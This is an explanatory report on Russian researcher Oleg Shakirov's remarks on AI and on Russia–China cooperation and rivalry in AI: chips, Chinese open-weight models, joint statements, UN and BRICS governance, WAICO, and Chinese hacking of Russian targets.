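# Oleg Shakirov on Russia–China cooperation and divergence in artificial intelligence

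## Oleg Shakirov and his work on Russia, China and AI

Oleg Shakirov is a Russian researcher of cyber policy and arms control and a doctoral student at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. He previously worked mostly at Moscow think tanks. He approaches artificial intelligence (AI) through his work on security. He has published notes on Russia's first national AI strategy and a report on Russian specialists' views on AI in the management of nuclear forces, and has made several short public remarks on Russia's position in digital technology.

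The relationship between Russia and China in AI involves most of these interests. Both governments treat AI as a priority and speak of cooperating on it. Russia has needed Chinese technology more since 2022, when Western sanctions cut it off from many of its earlier suppliers. Both states also have nuclear weapons and a say in the international talks on military AI. Shakirov is not known to have discussed this relationship as a whole in any article, chapter, talk or interview, so readers have to gather his views from shorter statements.

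### Career

Shakirov graduated from the International Faculty of South Ural State University in 2010 and took a master's degree at SAIS in 2015. From 2016 to 2019 he was an expert on foreign policy and security at the Center for Strategic Research, a Moscow policy institute. These dates come from *Shakirov, Oleg I* (2021), a profile by PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation and global security. From 2017 he was PIR Center's contact person for a network of research institutes around the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and in 2018 he worked on the network's project on the future of conventional arms control. In August 2021, the date of the profile, he was a consultant at PIR Center and an analyst at SearchInform, a Russian information-security company.

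Defense One, an American defence news site, lists him on its author page, *Oleg Shakirov*, as a senior expert at the Center for Advanced Governance, also in Moscow, and co-host of the podcast *Peace Enforcement*. In his one article there, he argued that the Biden administration should have done more to involve Russia in its talks on ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. The European Leadership Network's biography, *Oleg Shakirov*, also lists a post at the Russian Diplomatic Academy, the foreign ministry's school, and a position as a visiting scholar in autumn 2022 at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs. Fletcher hosted him again for a talk in October 2024.

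He still appears to be at SAIS, where the Institute for Security and Technology's profile page *Oleg Shakirov* listed him as a PhD student in June 2026. It gave his interests as negotiations on cyber norms, arms control and the cyber side of the Russia–Ukraine war. None of these biographies lists China or AI as a specialty. He writes as a specialist on Russian documents and debates but as an informed outsider on Chinese policy, which somewhat affects how much weight his remarks carry.

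### What he has written on AI

Shakirov has published little on AI. In October 2019 he published notes on Russia's first National AI Strategy, which President Vladimir Putin had just approved by decree. In November 2023 he surveyed the Russian-language literature for the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London think tank, in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). His later material on AI consists of posts on the social network Bluesky. In several posts from September to November 2025, Shakirov (2025) remarked on Russia's weakness in computing power and on the hackers who target Russia.

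Later Russian policy on AI built on the strategy he discussed in 2019. In it, the government set out to expand research over ten years, invest in software and hardware, improve the supply of data, and train, keep and attract specialists. *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019), a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also covers the strategy's principles, which range from human rights and transparency to support for competition. One principle, technological sovereignty, matters a good deal for relations with China. It means, roughly, the ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers, so replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones would not obviously bring Russia any closer to it.

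CSET also published the full text in English, as *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), and its editors described the goals for 2024 and 2030 as qualitative. People can easily disagree about whether Russia has met goals of this kind. The goals were meant to make Russia a leading AI power, but six years later Shakirov did not think it was one.

### How he works

Shakirov's method is easiest to see in two articles on cyber policy that fall between the strategy notes and the nuclear report. In *Кто придёт с кибермечом* ("Whoever Comes to Us With a Cyber Sword"), Shakirov (2020) compared Russian and American ideas about deterring cyberattacks. He examined how each government interprets deterrence, first in official documents and then in conduct. He thought it too early to say whether such deterrence works.

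Much of the article deals with terminology. Americans tend to speak of cybersecurity, the protection of computer systems, networks and data. Russian officials prefer "information security", which also covers the influence of information on public opinion and political life. Shakirov therefore took his definitions from a glossary that Russian and American experts had agreed on. He found that Washington relies mainly on the threat of retaliation, while Moscow emphasises defence. Russia does not officially display its ability to retaliate, but Shakirov looked beyond its documents to officials' remarks and to reports of attacks that others attribute to Russia. From these, he thought it fair to assume that Moscow also regards retaliation as a possible strategy.

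In March 2021, a UN working group on information security, launched at Russia's initiative and open to all member states, adopted its report by consensus. Andrey Krutskikh, Putin's special representative on the subject, called this "a triumphant success for the Russian diplomacy". Shakirov was less enthusiastic in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. He acknowledged real demand for the forum, which 119 states had voted for in 2018, but thought the participants had only set the fundamental questions aside. He also noted that the Russian resolution received fewer votes in 2020 than in 2018, while the rival American one received more.

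Votes and signatures are useful for checking claims that states act in blocs. Shakirov counted 63 states, plus the European Union, that signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in October 2025. Russia and China signed, as did the United Kingdom and 12 EU members, but the United States, France, Germany and India did not. When Russia and China take the same position at the UN, they may therefore just be part of a much larger majority.

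The closest he comes to publishing a reading of Chinese official texts is a thread from the same month about hacking, not AI. China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, had accused the United States of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Shakirov observed that the technical evidence consisted of descriptions and some screenshots, with no samples of the malicious code, and that the attackers' internet addresses were redacted, as is usual in Chinese reports. He also noted that the ministry emphasised the damage the attack could have done to critical infrastructure, and thought this was probably a response to American accusations about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington links to the Chinese state. Three days later he reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had made the connection explicitly. His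 inference held up, but this is only one case, and it comes from a neighbouring field.

For the 2023 report, he used Russian military journals for early warning and the command of nuclear forces, and international relations journals for arms control and strategic stability. He found that the two groups of authors only occasionally overlap. The officers write about technical matters and the others about diplomacy, which is a reason to be careful about attributing a single view to Russia.

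Much of Shakirov's report *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* consists of other people's opinions, so views in it should be attributed to him with care. For example, it cites the view of Vasily Burenok, the president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, that AI systems are becoming one of the main fields of scientific and technological progress. Shakirov himself considers Burenok among the most prominent authors on military AI. He also gives his own views in the recommendations, where he urges the nuclear powers, among other things, to compile a shared glossary of AI terms.

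In the posts, Shakirov's own views are harder to distinguish from those he relays. On 31 October 2025, he posted a remark on computing power nine minutes after recommending an article on drone warfare by Yury Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian General Staff, and the defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov. The remark's general claim may well restate their argument, but the regret about Russia's lag, which opens with "Alas", seems to be his own.

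ELN commissioned Shakirov's survey as one of four, with the others covering Chinese, French and British thinking. The overview paper *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), by other writers, draws on all four to set out where the nuclear powers agree and disagree. Any comparison it makes between Russia and China is its own, since Shakirov's survey covers only the Russian debate.

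### Sanctions and the turn to China

Linke's (2023) study for the French defence ministry, *Alliance russo-chinoise dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle*, dates Russia's move towards China to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and Western states imposed a first round of sanctions. From then on, Moscow looked increasingly to China as an economic, financial, technological and military partner. The two governments later declared 2020 and 2021 years of scientific and technological cooperation, focused on AI, robotics and biotechnology. Analysts at CSET who examined that programme noted that China was investing far more in AI research than Russia, so the partnership was already unequal before Russia lost its Western suppliers.

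It lost them after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union and their allies restricted exports of advanced chips and much other technology to Russia, and many companies left the Russian market. For AI, the most serious loss was in compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The Russian government has acknowledged the effect of these restrictions. In February 2024 Putin signed an update to the 2019 strategy with some 40 pages of changes, and the state news agency TASS quoted a new passage that lists "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" among the causes of new challenges.

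Less than a year later, on 1 January 2025, the Kremlin published instructions from Putin telling the government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the leader of its AI effort, to "ensure further co-operation" with China in AI research and development, according to the Reuters report in Business Recorder's *Putin orders Russian govt and top bank to develop AI cooperation*. The Council on Foreign Relations researcher Konstantinovsky (2025) notes in *China-Russia Relations January 2025* that the instructions also raised the possibility of an international journal for the results. Such instructions are good evidence of what Putin wanted, but not of what Chinese partners would supply. Ties with Beijing had already given Russia access to technology and equipment that sanctions blocked, according to Kyiv Independent's *Putin orders Russian government, top bank to cooperate with China on AI*.

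By July 2026 Sberbank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, was telling the Chinese outlet SINA that talks had reached the stage of concrete projects, including joint degrees for AI engineers. The source is *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026), a statement by the AI Alliance, a Russian industry association. Vedyakhin chairs the association's supervisory board and has good reason to describe the work as well advanced.

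Russian law has meanwhile made room for foreign technology. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed an AI law in 2026 that distinguishes "sovereign" from "national" models. A sovereign model is one that a Russian company has developed and deployed entirely on its own, with the data on servers inside the country. A national model may contain foreign components if they are open source. This second category seems to allow Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. Using such models does not really fit the 2019 sense of technological sovereignty, but it spares a Russian company the cost of training a large model from scratch.

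### Terms of the diplomatic debate

Two organisations in civil AI diplomacy have similar aims. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China initiated. The AI Alliance Network is a Russian-led network of national AI associations from other countries, many of them in BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and have since enlarged.

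The P5 are the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that states use to warn, order and manage their nuclear forces. Some authors add communications and write NC3, as in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). REAIM is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026.

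Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, discusses them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States disagree on the exact definition, so two governments can both support a ban on LAWS and have quite different weapons in mind.

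## Technology cooperation and Russia's dependence on China

On 31 October 2025, Shakirov wrote on Bluesky that the transition to digital warfare would make the power of states and alliances depend "on compute much more than on territorial or resource control". He added that Russia lags behind in this race and will continue to.

Most of Shakirov's post comes from the article on drone warfare that he had just recommended. In its English version, *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026) write that computing power will matter more than territory or resources to the power of countries and alliances, which is nearly Shakirov's first sentence. They also expect Russia to fall behind the world leaders in the medium term because it lacks the competence, the production capacity and a large enough market, but they believe it has the resources and scientific potential to fix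 this if it acts quickly. Shakirov adds regret and a gloomier forecast, with no end date or remedy. The gloomier forecast may not be deliberate, since a two-sentence post leaves little room for qualifications.

Shakirov does not mention China in the post, and AI is not the article's main concern. Baluyevsky and Pukhov expect AI to remain secondary on the battlefield for a long time. They care about compute because satellites, sensors and networks also need it. China is relevant because it is Russia's most likely source of the technology it lacks.

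### How far behind Russia is

Executives at Russia's two main AI developers, Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, have since said much the same as Shakirov. On 23 September 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026). He said the winner today is whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of computing capacity. Kommersant (2026) also reports his view that Chinese companies face no limits on capacity. This is surely an exaggeration, since they compete with one another for scarce chips, but their supply is far larger than Russia's.

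Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, also estimated the lag at six months in an October interview with Vesti (2026), and at about twelve months behind the best American models. He blamed access to chips and called the lag "not fatal". Business FM (2026) reported that Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed with Gref at a security conference. The station's other report from the event said that participants expected the gap to grow because of a lack of computing capacity.

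Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko sounded more optimistic. A day after Gref's remarks, Vedomosti (2026) quoted him as saying that Russian models compete with foreign ones and surpass them in some areas. Both men could be right, because a model can lead at particular tasks and still trail overall. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, said at Gref's conference that making models larger eventually brings smaller gains, so how people use them matters more.

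Gref cited "all estimates" for the six-month figure but named none, and a bank trying to buy chips has an obvious reason to blame the lag on a shortage of them. The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, instead attributes the lag to weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the emigration of specialists. He describes Sberbank's main model, GigaChat, as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. If he is right, Chinese chips would solve only part of the problem.

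The newest version, GigaChat 4, came out in November 2026. It can take in a million tokens at once, or 2,000 to 2,500 pages of text (Chugueva, 2026, *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*). This capacity does not show whether the six-month gap has narrowed.

Russian data centres also face shortages of electricity and building sites, which China can do little to relieve, whatever it sells. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* puts the capacity of all Russian data centres at about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, excluding unregistered cryptocurrency mining. This was roughly 1% of the country's generating capacity, and only some of it would have served AI. Finding land for a single 60-megawatt site can take companies up to three years.

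### What the two sides have agreed

In the order published in January 2025, Putin made Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and Gref responsible for cooperation with China and expected a progress report by April (Chen, *Russian leader Putin tells government and top bank to work with China*). Three weeks earlier, he had announced that Russia would develop AI with its BRICS partners and other countries (Free Malaysia Today, *Putin orders Russian government and top bank to develop AI cooperation*, 2025). China was therefore one of several partners, though the only one with its own order.

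No Chinese official signed the order, and Chen mentions no budget. The closest thing to a Chinese reply came on 9 January, when Voice of America reported that the president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute had said China planned to work more with Sberbank. Konstantinovsky cites the remark, which was friendly but contained no commitment.

In May 2026, during Putin's visit to China, the Moscow technical university Skoltech and Qingdao University of Science and Technology signed an agreement to set up an International Joint Laboratory of AI for Industry (Skoltech, 2026). The laboratory has a site at each university and a head from each side. It will study a type of neural network proposed by its Chinese head, computing systems for autonomous decisions in industry, AI for making synthetic rubber, and the use of digital models to manage industrial equipment. The universities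 held an inauguration ceremony, formed a steering committee, and agreed to apply together for grants and industry projects, but they announced no budget. They had yet to develop the planned software platform and factory applications.

In July 2026, Vedyakhin of Sberbank spoke of concrete projects in regulation and technology, as well as the joint degrees for engineers. The two sides are aligning their approaches to standards for the accountability and security of AI systems, and their technology projects cover cybersecurity and smart cities. The AI Alliance statement that reports this does not specify a contract, sum, university or starting date.

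Two months later, another Sberbank manager was more cautious. A Russian-Chinese expert council on AI, which Sberbank had initiated with the support of two Russian ministries, held its first meeting in Irkutsk on 19–20 September 2026. Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at the bank, hoped the council would make it possible to move "from discussions to real joint projects", the Irkutsk news site SIA (2026) reported. His remark casts doubt on whether projects were already well under way in July. Yao Jia, of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, was more optimistic and thought both countries were ready to create competitive products together. Neznamov himself announced only an invitation to a Moscow conference and a joint team for a programming olympiad.

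Cooperation has produced the most in education, largely because it began there long before the order. Moscow State University (MSU) and the Beijing Institute of Technology have run a joint university in Shenzhen since 2017, which expected to have 5,000 students in 2026. In November 2025 the joint university reported that it had created two laboratories, one of them for AI algorithms, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*. MSU's new AI faculty is discussing joint laboratories and degrees of its own with Chinese partners.

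Russia and China started with little joint AI research. CSET counted 296 English-language AI papers by Chinese and Russian co-authors between 2010 and 2019, about 2% of Russia's output in the field and less than 0.1% of China's. American and Chinese researchers produced nearly 129 times as many together. CSET also found 12 private AI investment deals between Russia and China from 2016 to 2019, worth $879 million. Most of the money went from Russia to China, at a time when Russia still had other choices. Sanctions and the war have changed a good deal since then.

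### Chips

Russia produces no advanced chips. Its supercomputers for training AI run on older Nvidia models and date from before the full-scale war, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). There is at least one exception, MSU-270, which MSU launched in 2024. T-invariant reports that its builders bought the Nvidia chips through a Chinese company. The tender documents listed the components under an invented brand, Solar Peak. Russia has thus obtained American chips through China, which is also a possible source of Chinese-made chips.

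Sberbank would like to buy Chinese chips openly. During Putin's visit in May 2026, Gref told Russian television that he hoped to run GigaChat on them, but did not say which ones. Bryanski reported for Reuters that China's largest internet companies were rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese chip, which still trails Nvidia's H200. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* expected Sberbank to wait a long time behind ByteDance and Alibaba. By late November Sberbank still had no deal to announce, and a person with knowledge of the talks had told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

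The sums involved help to explain why. www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to make 750,000 processors in 2026, with a low share of usable ones, and that the Chinese company ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth of chips. Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026) reports that Sberbank expected to earn about 500 billion roubles from AI in 2026. That is just under $6 billion at September's exchange rate, so ByteDance's order was worth nearly as much as Russia's leading AI company expected to earn from AI in a year.

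In March 2026, VTB, another large Russian bank, nevertheless began installing Chinese graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. Its deputy president, Vadim Kulik, said they performed reliably and required few changes to the bank's systems. VTB uses them for tasks such as computer vision, speech recognition and text analysis. An engineer told T-invariant that such work is feasible on Chinese chips but that creating new models on them is much harder.

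Part of the difficulty is software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through a system called CUDA, which Vedyakhin called the industry standard in an interview for Bryanski and Fabrichnaya's *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. He said any other chip would struggle to set a new standard. A Russian company that moves to Huawei has to adapt its code, which then gives it a new reason to stay with Huawei.

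Chinese factories have also not taken over production of Russia's own processors. Two Russian companies designed the Elbrus and Baikal lines but relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped shipments after Russia invaded Ukraine. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors remained in Taiwan. The Russian government looked into moving production to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong. However, The Russia Program reports that Chinese manufacturers are unwilling to make chips for Russia because they fear American secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with sanctioned ones.

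In June 2026 Sberbank presented a prototype processor that computes with light, a possible Russian alternative to Chinese hardware. It performs more than a billion matrix multiplications a second, according to Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026). Matrix multiplication is the main operation in large AI models. The bank also claims that its optical core uses over 30% less energy than comparable electronics. The speed is hard to compare with a GPU's without knowing the size of the matrices. The processor is also only a prototype, and Sberbank is a long way from producing the thousands of chips that training requires.

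Kazakhstan may be a more practical alternative. Putin has signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission, and the Kazakh company Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips. But its owner, Timur Turlov, has cut his business links to Russia, and neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said it will move any services. Using these servers would also mean relying on American technology again, which carries the risk of American sanctions.

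### Models and standards

Open-weight models are easier to obtain than chips, since anyone can download them. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-lite and T-Pro models on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained them further on Russian-language data. T-Pro 2.0 uses the newer Qwen 3. T-Bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch.

The Russia Program cites reports that some prominent models from Yandex and Sberbank are also built on Chinese models, and argues that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch. Vedyakhin maintains that members of the AI Alliance have done so. T-Bank's case is clear because the bank published its models and their origins, but this does not show whether Sberbank's GigaChat was built on a Chinese model.

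Dependence on a model differs from dependence on a chip supplier, because Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that T-Bank already runs on its own computers. But Alibaba could decline to release its next model, and the old copy would soon be dated in a field where being six months behind matters. In July 2026, Vedyakhin said a discussion about restricting access to Chinese models confirmed that the Alliance was right to build its own.

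Harmonising technical standards was on the Irkutsk council's agenda, and Vedyakhin lists standards among Sberbank's areas of cooperation, but neither SIA nor the AI Alliance names a standard that both countries have adopted. Russian developers may end up following Chinese practice anyway, by programming Chinese chips and adapting Chinese models. The Russia Program expects this to give China the kind of influence the United States had when Russian companies relied on American software. It wants Washington to offer Russian developers open American models instead, so it has some interest in making the Chinese alternative look worrying.

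### The official case and the price

Russian officials present this cooperation as a way to make Russia more sovereign. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Vedyakhin said that Russia and China share the task of securing technological sovereignty in AI, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta. In May, Putin said that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop homegrown models, which it could use in sensitive areas such as government and defence. Sberbank offers "sovereign AI" to countries in the Global South, although Vedyakhin admitted that it would at first be slower and less smart than China's DeepSeek and American models.

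This argument has some merit, because a country with its own models can refuse a bad offer from a foreign supplier, and Chinese chips would at least be beyond Washington's direct control. But it holds only if Russia has enough compute to keep its models competitive, and Sberbank's own executives say it does not. If they are right, more Chinese chips would improve Russia's models but also make the country more dependent on China.

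Russia's contribution in return is less clear. Chinese chipmakers can sell to Russian banks and test their products there, but China's own companies are much bigger buyers. Russian universities offer expertise, such as Skoltech's in the reliability of AI systems. Konstantinovsky thinks China will probably want submarine and helicopter technology and military data in exchange for help with AI. This forecast is plausible, since Russia's military technology is worth more to China than its language models.

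### Spying on a partner

China may already be trying to obtain such secrets by hacking. Shakirov keeps a list of threat intelligence reports, in which security researchers describe hacking groups and their methods. When he updated it in October 2025, it covered around 190 reports on 55 groups that target Russia. He could not reliably link most of the groups to a particular state, but those he could link came most often from China and Ukraine.

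The list places China, Russia's most important partner, next to a country with which Russia is at war. It is good evidence that researchers keep finding Chinese groups attacking Russian targets despite the partnership. It is much weaker evidence of how much of the hacking is Chinese, because a group appears only if somebody detects it and publishes the findings, and Shakirov then comes across them. Careful hackers are likely to be missing, and researchers may be slow to name a friendly government. Two companies can also track the same hackers under different names.

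A bigger problem is that most of the groups are unattributed, and the ranking could change if many of them worked for a third country. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites XDSpy, which has operated since at least 2011, mostly against Russia, as an example of how hard attribution is. A count of groups also doesn't measure harm, since one group that steals submarine designs may matter more than ten that send clumsy emails. Shakirov's summary does not separate AI companies from other targets.

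The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 told Politico that Chinese hacking groups, including Mustang Panda and Tonto Team, had spied on Russian aerospace and defence firms and stolen information on weapons, including nuclear submarines. Konstantinovsky, who cites this claim, notes that other intelligence services did not seem to confirm it. In January 2025, Govorit Moskva reported that Yandex suspected its data had leaked into DeepSeek's training.

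Governments often spy on countries they cooperate with, so this need not stop the joint degrees or chip purchases. But it gives Russia's security services a reason to keep Chinese systems out of the most sensitive work, which may partly explain why Putin wants homegrown models for government and defence.

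## Shared positions on civil AI governance

Russia and China find it easier to agree on how the world should govern civilian AI than on chips or data, mainly because agreement requires little of them and neither has to hand over any technology. Both want the UN to play the central role while each state keeps control of AI at home. They also call for helping developing countries and object to any country using a technological lead to dominate others.

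### The joint statements

Xi Jinping and Putin set out these positions in the *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which they signed on 8 May to mark the 80th anniversary of victory in the Second World War. According to Xinhua's summary of the AI passages, *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), the presidents supported a central role for the UN but stressed respect for national sovereignty and each country's laws. These aims can conflict, since a UN regulator with real powers would sometimes have to overrule national law. The two governments seem to want a forum that includes every state but does not require any of them to change their domestic rules.

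The presidents also said that AI should not become a geopolitical tool for "certain countries" to maintain hegemony, and they opposed malicious disruption of the international AI supply chain. They were clearly referring to American restrictions on chip exports. Both countries have suffered from these, so the complaint is sincere enough, but it is aimed at Washington and would not help a Russian bank that came to depend on Huawei.

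Russia and China committed to very little. Their clearest mutual promise was to support each other's 2025 events, the World AI Conference in China and the Global Digital Forum in Russia. Otherwise, Russia mostly expressed approval. It praised China's work on a UN resolution about AI capacity-building, meaning training and other support that help poorer countries develop and use AI. It also welcomed a Chinese action plan on the same subject, but this does not oblige Russia to fund or follow the plan. Russia said it was willing to cooperate through two Chinese-led bodies, a group of friends of AI capacity-building at the UN and the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center.

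Xinhua mentions no Chinese praise for a Russian AI initiative in return, though as a Chinese state agency it may have left out something that flattered Moscow. In *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), Przychodniak, of the Polish Institute of International Affairs, compares the two countries' joint statements since 2022 and argues that discrepancies in them help identify contentious issues. The 2025 passages on AI contain no open quarrel, but the roles are unequal, with Russia approving what China proposes.

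The two leaders issued another statement during Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to MLex's *China, Russia pledge closer AI, cybersecurity ties during Putin Visit* (2026), they promised to deepen cooperation in AI and the digital economy and to do more against cybercrime. The US-based Asia Society reports that the AI pledges also covered global governance. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi promised to speed up work on AI. The opening section of the *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the relationship as one of non-alliance that is not directed against any third country. This leaves China free to deal with Washington as well.

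Donald Trump left Beijing only days before Putin arrived. He and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* China can try to shape the rules both through the UN and in direct talks with the United States, the other leading AI power. Russia has no part in that dialogue and has fewer alternatives to the UN, so it probably needs the UN more than China does.

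### From the General Assembly to BRICS

The General Assembly adopted China's capacity-building resolution unanimously in 2024. The resolution is poor evidence of a Russian-Chinese bloc because the United States accepted it too. The United States had led its own AI resolution that year, as *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes.

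China has since built on the resolution through the group of friends. The Chinese and Zambian ambassadors chaired the group's meeting in New York on 5 May 2026, which more than 120 representatives attended, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Sharing the chair with an African country fits China's claim to speak alongside developing countries as well as on their behalf.

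Two newer UN bodies have broader tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to supply expertise, much as UN panels do on climate change, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. The General Assembly settled how both would work in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The United Nations' July draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), confines both to non-military AI, so Russia and China can support them without accepting limits on their armed forces.

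The United States opposed the effort. The day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council. China wanted every country to take part, so that governance would not be limited to wealthy nations. CSIS thinks China appears ready to fill the vacuum left by American withdrawal. It also doubts that the Dialogue can achieve much soon without the United States, the leading AI power, which would make China's gain mostly reputational.

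Russia takes the new bodies seriously but talks about them more defensively. In December 2025 the foreign ministry's board discussed how to defend Russia's approaches to AI in international negotiations, with special attention to the Panel and the Dialogue, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). The board also called for promoting Russian AI "experience and solutions" in developing countries, where China is seeking the same customers and has more to sell.

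In BRICS, both governments have to accommodate other large members, including Brazil and India. The group's leaders adopted their first separate declaration on global AI governance at the 2025 Rio de Janeiro summit. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's chief BRICS negotiator, called it a milestone. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, he said the members want the UN to have a central coordinating role, with governance based on national law, sovereignty, data protection and human rights. But he thought it was too early to speak of a unified BRICS framework. The group has not developed common rules.

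*Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation*, an article in a Russian university journal, explains well how the members can agree on so much and still have no rules. It uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which parties endorse the same principle because each can interpret it to suit its own interests. "Sovereignty" seems to work this way. Russia can take it to mean protection from foreign suppliers, while China, itself a supplier, can take it to mean freedom from American interference. The two readings conflict once Russia has to decide how much Chinese technology to let in.

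The article's own evidence is a study of how often, and in what context, BRICS leaders used "sovereignty", "inclusiveness" and "fairness" in their declarations from 2020 to 2025. Their use of "sovereignty" shifted from politics in general towards technology. The study is a fair measure of the leaders' concerns, but not of whether they mean the same thing by these words. The article's practical proposals, such as faster mutual recognition of certificates and a joint language model for the Global South, would be a better test of agreement because members would have to accept one another's rules or share costs.

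Russia and China have also signed an AI declaration as members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic group. The declaration's opening, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, lists the leaders of nine member states but not the leader of India, which is also a member.

### WAICO and the AI Alliance Network

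China's most ambitious step in civil AI diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Less than a year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO is based. Oreshkin, of Putin's administration, signed for Russia. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. At least eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with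 Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The founders' broad aims for the organisation include wider access to AI technologies and services, as well as safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The agreement also invokes the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. His presence helps China present WAICO as an addition to the UN system, although the organisation is legally independent of the UN.

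Formally, the agreement gives China no special rights. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, reviewed it for the newspaper Kommersant in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority", 2026). Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. If all 29 founders voted, 20 could carry a decision against the wishes of Russia or China, so Russia would not have the veto it holds in the UN Security Council.

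Sytnik doubts that equal votes are enough, because most states take part in discussing the rules for AI while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. She asks whether WAICO will give the Global South real technological weight or merely extend China's influence. China also offers benefits that do not depend on votes. It plans to provide 5,000 training places in AI and has proposed introducing its Mazu early weather warning system in 30 countries, according to a Xinhua interview with Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

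The AI Alliance Network is smaller, and its members are national associations and universities, so it cannot make commitments on behalf of governments. According to Sberbank's Vedyakhin in *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (Khaleej Times, 2025), the network had 17 associations from 14 countries in November 2025, a year after its creation, with more than 7,000 partners between them. The Russian AI Alliance chaired its secretariat that year. Its main project was a study of promising AI research, which involved over 200 scientists from 25 countries and workshops in countries including Morocco and China. The network also runs training and shares experience of regulation, and it was negotiating with associations and universities in eight Arab countries about joining.

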